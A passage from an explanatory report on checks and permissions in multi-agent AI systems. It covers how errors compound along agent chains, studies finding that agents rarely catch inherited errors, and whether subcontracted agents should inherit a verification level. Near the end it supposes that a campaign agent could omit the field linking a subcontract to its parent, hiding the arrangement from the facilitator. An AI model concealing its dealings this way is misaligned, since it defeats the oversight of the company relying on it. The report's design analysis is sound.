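| Inherited errors caught at each step | Bad outputs after 3 agents | After 10 agents | In a very long chain |
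|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 40.1% | 100% |
| 30% | 10.5% | 14.7% | 14.9% |
| 80% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Catching 80% of inherited errors keeps even a very long chain close to the 5% error rate of a single agent. Even perfect checks between agents can't get below 5%, because nobody has checked the last agent's work, so the company's own check at the end is valuable. If that check also catches 80% of errors, about 1.2% of results from three agents that check each other's work are still bad, compared with about 2.9% if the company's check is the only one.

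The model behind these figures treats work as either good or bad and assumes that errors and missed checks are independent. That independence is doubtful when several agents use the same AI model. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes a more detailed model that measures how strongly each agent responds to misleading information.

Agents may catch few inherited errors unless someone gives them a proper check to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

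*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its visible symptom. In 90% of failed runs by one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error that the system hadn't used. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch errors in time, but it suggests that evidence of the errors was available for earlier checks to find.

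### Whether a subcontract should inherit the level

If the company requires level 3, the simplest rule is to require level 3 for every subcontract. This prevents the campaign agent from saving money with weaker checks that put the company at risk. But it also wastes money, because the main contract may need level 3 only because the job includes publishing, while an agent that draws from a public brief needs no more than a trial task.

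Sharma's rules don't require a subcontract to use the same level as its parent. A sensible compromise is to require the same level only when the subcontract shares whatever made the main contract risky. If the drawing agent receives photographs of an unreleased product, it also needs level 3, because an attestation of the campaign agent's computer does little to protect photographs once they are on someone else's computer. If the drawing agent receives only the poster's text, the company can accept a lower level for the subcontract.

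This works best if the campaign agent passes on as few permissions as possible. Tomašev and colleagues propose that it give a subcontractor only the permissions needed for that part of the task, so the drawing agent would never get access to the social media account.

Even a low-risk subcontract can need good checks, so the company can allow level 2 for the drawing but require someone to check the date before publication.

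The company should put these conditions in the main contract, since the campaign agent pays for the extra checks and the company suffers if they are missing. Enforcing the conditions is harder, because PACT links a subcontract to its parent through a field that the campaign agent could leave out. The facilitator would then see two unrelated contracts. For the photographs, the company could check the drawing agent's attestation itself and send them to that agent directly, without relying on the campaign agent. But the campaign agent would have to reveal its supplier, and it may refuse the job instead.
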